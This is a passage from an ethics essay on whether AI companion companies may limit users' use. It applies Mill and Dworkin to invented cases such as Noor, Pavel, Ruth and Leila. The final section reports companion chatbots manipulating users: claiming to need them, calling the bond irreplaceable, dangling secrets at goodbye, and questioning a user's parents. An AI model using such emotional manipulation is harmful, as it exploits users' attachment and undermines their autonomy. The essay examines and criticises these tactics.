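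Evidence that a user wants her use limited is more convincing if it predates the intervention. A user who has said she wants to cut down, or has tried and failed, has given her own reason for a limit. If her only sign of trouble is that she chats a lot, a company should ask whether she wants to chat less before assuming that she does.

### Whether a limit would help, and whether something milder would do

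A limit can fail to help because the user switches to another chatbot, and it can hurt, as the distress after sudden companion changes suggests. The number of people it affects by mistake matters too. Suppose a company caps everyone flagged by the invented detector described earlier, which was right about 900 users and wrong about 999. If the cap gives each dependent user a benefit B and costs each of the others C, it does more good than harm only if

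900 × B > 999 × C

To do at least as much good as harm, an intervention would have to benefit each dependent user at least 1.11 times as much as it harms each wrongly flagged one. If 600 of the 900 dependent users moved to another app and gained nothing, the benefit to each of the other 300 would have to be at least 3.33 times that harm. A break prompt could easily meet this standard because it does almost no harm to wrongly flagged users, but a cap on use might not, if it takes away someone's only company.

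In *On Liberty*, Mill opposed limiting the number of beer houses to reduce temptation, because that inconveniences everyone for the sake of the few who drink too much. He also thought that a tax meant only to make drink harder to get differs from a ban only in degree. By that reasoning, a compulsory five-minute wait to use a chatbot also differs from a ban only in degree.

Limits might also leave people less able to manage for themselves, because people learn self-control partly by exercising it. Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism under seven conditions, counts the developmental value of choice among the four strongest standard objections to it. But the phone users whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut down on apps were still using them less six weeks after the payments ended, so outside pressure doesn't always weaken self-control.

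Companies have not published trials of measures milder than a usage cap, so nobody can yet say that those measures have failed. A user who ignores ten break prompts has not shown that she needs a cap, because she may be unable to stop or may not want to, and the company cannot tell which from her clicks. It could learn more by asking her once whether she would like help cutting down.

Immediate danger to a user justifies a brief interruption and contact with someone who can help, because the company has no time to test a gentler message first. But most emotional dependence develops slowly enough to leave time for milder measures.

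### Who could be trusted to judge

Mill thought that even an ordinary person knows far more about his own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that others may offer or even force advice and encouragement on him, but "he himself is the final judge". Mill's strongest argument against interfering in people's private lives was that the public would probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place.

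Mill's practical case against interference is that adults usually know their own interests best. A chatbot company could reply that it may have years of a user's conversations and see a pattern she has missed, such as opening the chatbot after every quarrel. Dworkin also argues, in *Paternalism* (an older essay with the same title as the encyclopedia entry), that Mill's practical case supports only a presumption against interference, which would give way if someone could show that a certain kind of intervention reliably helped.

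But the company sees only what users type, so it doesn't know that Desmond's daughter stayed with him all weekend. Its financial interests could also tempt it to describe a dependent user as contented or, if it charges a flat fee, to limit a user who is expensive to serve and claim the limit is for that user's good. After OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that people have no reason to trust OpenAI or its competitors to choose for them. It called for companies to give users control or, failing that, to be open about what they were doing.

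Officials and voters may support limits on AI companions simply because they find it distasteful to love a chatbot. Mill warned that the public often ignores the happiness of the people it restrains and considers only its own preferences. People are also poor judges of which influences are manipulative. In experiments that Dworkin cites, people on the left mostly accepted nudges presented with left-wing examples and opposed the same nudges presented with right-wing ones, while people on the right did the opposite. People who dislike AI companions may likewise see them as manipulative and think a ban protects users.

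A company could earn some trust by publishing its criteria, giving users a reason for each limit and letting them appeal to a person. But users would need to trust the company least if they judged for themselves whether to limit their use.

### Four users

Noor, the 14-year-old from earlier examples, talks to a companion about quarrels with her mother. Pavel, another invented user, is housebound by illness and has no family nearby, and his companion is his main support. Ruth has set quiet hours from nine until midnight, and at ten, after a quarrel, she tries to lift them. Leila still talks to her companion 25 times a day, but suppose she has thought about this, enjoys it and doesn't want to cut down.

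The table shows the most forceful measure that each premise could support for each of them.

| Premise | Noor | Pavel | Ruth | Leila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot does harm | A cap or ban, as a precaution | Offers of human contact | A limit after quarrels | Information |
| The wish to continue is not fully her or his own | A limit that adults set | A question about what he wants | The quiet hours she chose | A question about what she wants |
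| The measure helps | A gradual reduction, with an adult's support | More human company alongside the companion | A delay, unless she switches chatbots | No limit |
| Nothing milder would do | A ban, only after safer features have failed | No limit | A wait before she can override | No limit |
| The intervener can be trusted | Legal rules and her parents' decisions | Help he can refuse | A limit on her own terms | Tools she can ignore |
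| **All five together** | **Safer features and a cap, with a gradual exit if those fail** | **Help finding people, with the companion left in place** | **Her quiet hours, with a short wait to lift them** | **Information and optional tools** |

Limiting use is easiest to justify in Noor's case because she is a child. Mill applied his principle only to adults, and in Dworkin's reading he put the burden of proof on those who oppose paternalism toward children. Her age means that limits can be justified despite doubts about whether use harms her or whether she is able to choose for herself, but it does not make a sudden ban less painful. A 17-year-old should have more say than Noor.

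For Pavel, the wrong intervention could be worse than none. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, a user quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* warned that people who were completely reliant on the model would "feel more alone than ever and then what?" Even if Pavel has not chosen his companion freely, because he has so few alternatives, that is a good reason to arrange a weekly visitor for him, not to take away the best option he has.

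The question in Ruth's case is whether the limit she set should still bind her when she wants to lift it. She was calm when she set it and had thought about her life as a whole. But she may now know something she didn't know then, perhaps that her boyfriend has threatened her and she needs advice. Mill thought people should generally keep the agreements they make with each other, even about matters that concern only themselves. But he would not let anyone sell himself into slavery, because a person cannot use his freedom to give up all future freedom.

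A good limit for Ruth would satisfy both points. It would let her choose in advance how long she must wait before lifting it, and it would never block a request for urgent help. She could cancel it on any day, and the change would take effect the next day, much as the limits in the phone experiment started the day after people set them. The company would then be enforcing her decision rather than its own.

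Leila is the hardest case for anyone who wants to limit use by the hour. Her twenty-five conversations a day look like dependence, and they might annoy the friend she has dinner with. The friend can say so or stop inviting her. Mill accepted such responses as a natural result of how people behave. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one person who uses a chatbot without ill effects defends the habit by saying, "I also don't let it consume my life," but another reports becoming less likely to seek out real people.

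To cap Leila's use, a company would have to decide that she is wrong about what makes a good life. Dworkin calls this strong paternalism, whereas a weak paternalist would interfere only when someone chooses a poor way of reaching their own goals. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, draws a similar distinction between judging people by their own standards, including those of an ideal version of themselves, and judging them by someone else's. Altman's phrase "however they define it" refers to Leila's own standards, and she is doing well by them. If she later tried to cut down and couldn't, her case would become more like Ruth's.

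### Whether removing a manipulative feature is paternalism

Some critics think that leaving users alone with a companion does not leave them free to choose, because the product interferes with their choices before anyone proposes a limit. The companions that Chen and Hiniker studied said they needed their users and called the relationship irreplaceable. When one woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious the concert was to her. Monti et al. (2026) argue that Replika risks dehumanizing its users by drawing emotional engagement from them when it can give nothing in return.

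The argument is convincing for particular tactics. When a companion hints at a secret just as a user says goodbye, removing the hint takes no option away from her, since she can still stay and talk. She never asked for the hint, and people who notice the purpose of such a tactic are less likely to keep talking out of curiosity. The hint therefore comes close to failing the test of whether an influence would still work if the user knew about it. Removing it would not be paternalism, because it would protect her from the company rather than from herself.

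Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, wants to prohibit undisclosed promotion in emotional conversations because it erodes users' autonomy. On a smaller scale, a Reddit user quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* found it "weirdly manipulative" that Character.AI asks people who are deleting their accounts, "you sure about this?" A plain warning that deletion is permanent would protect people from mistakes just as well.

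Even Mill allowed some restrictions of this kind. He did not think that sellers' profit from excessive drinking justified banning alcohol, since other people need those sellers for ordinary use. But *On Liberty* calls the sellers' interest in promoting excess "a real evil" that justifies restrictions on them which would otherwise infringe liberty. Mill declined to decide whether the law should punish the keeper of a gambling house but not the gambler.

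The case is different when users know about a feature and want it, as with some people who write jealous characters because they enjoy the drama. A law banning such characters for users' own good would be what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, which restricts one group (here, companies) to protect another that has accepted the risk. A company could instead leave jealousy off by default and let adults turn it on.

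Warmth and memory are harder to treat this way. They probably create more attachment than any single trick, but most users know about them and like their companion because of them. If a company made Desmond's companion colder to stop him from becoming dependent, it would be overruling him, and it would have to show that all five premises were true of him. The first would be hard to show, because he still plays cards on Thursdays.
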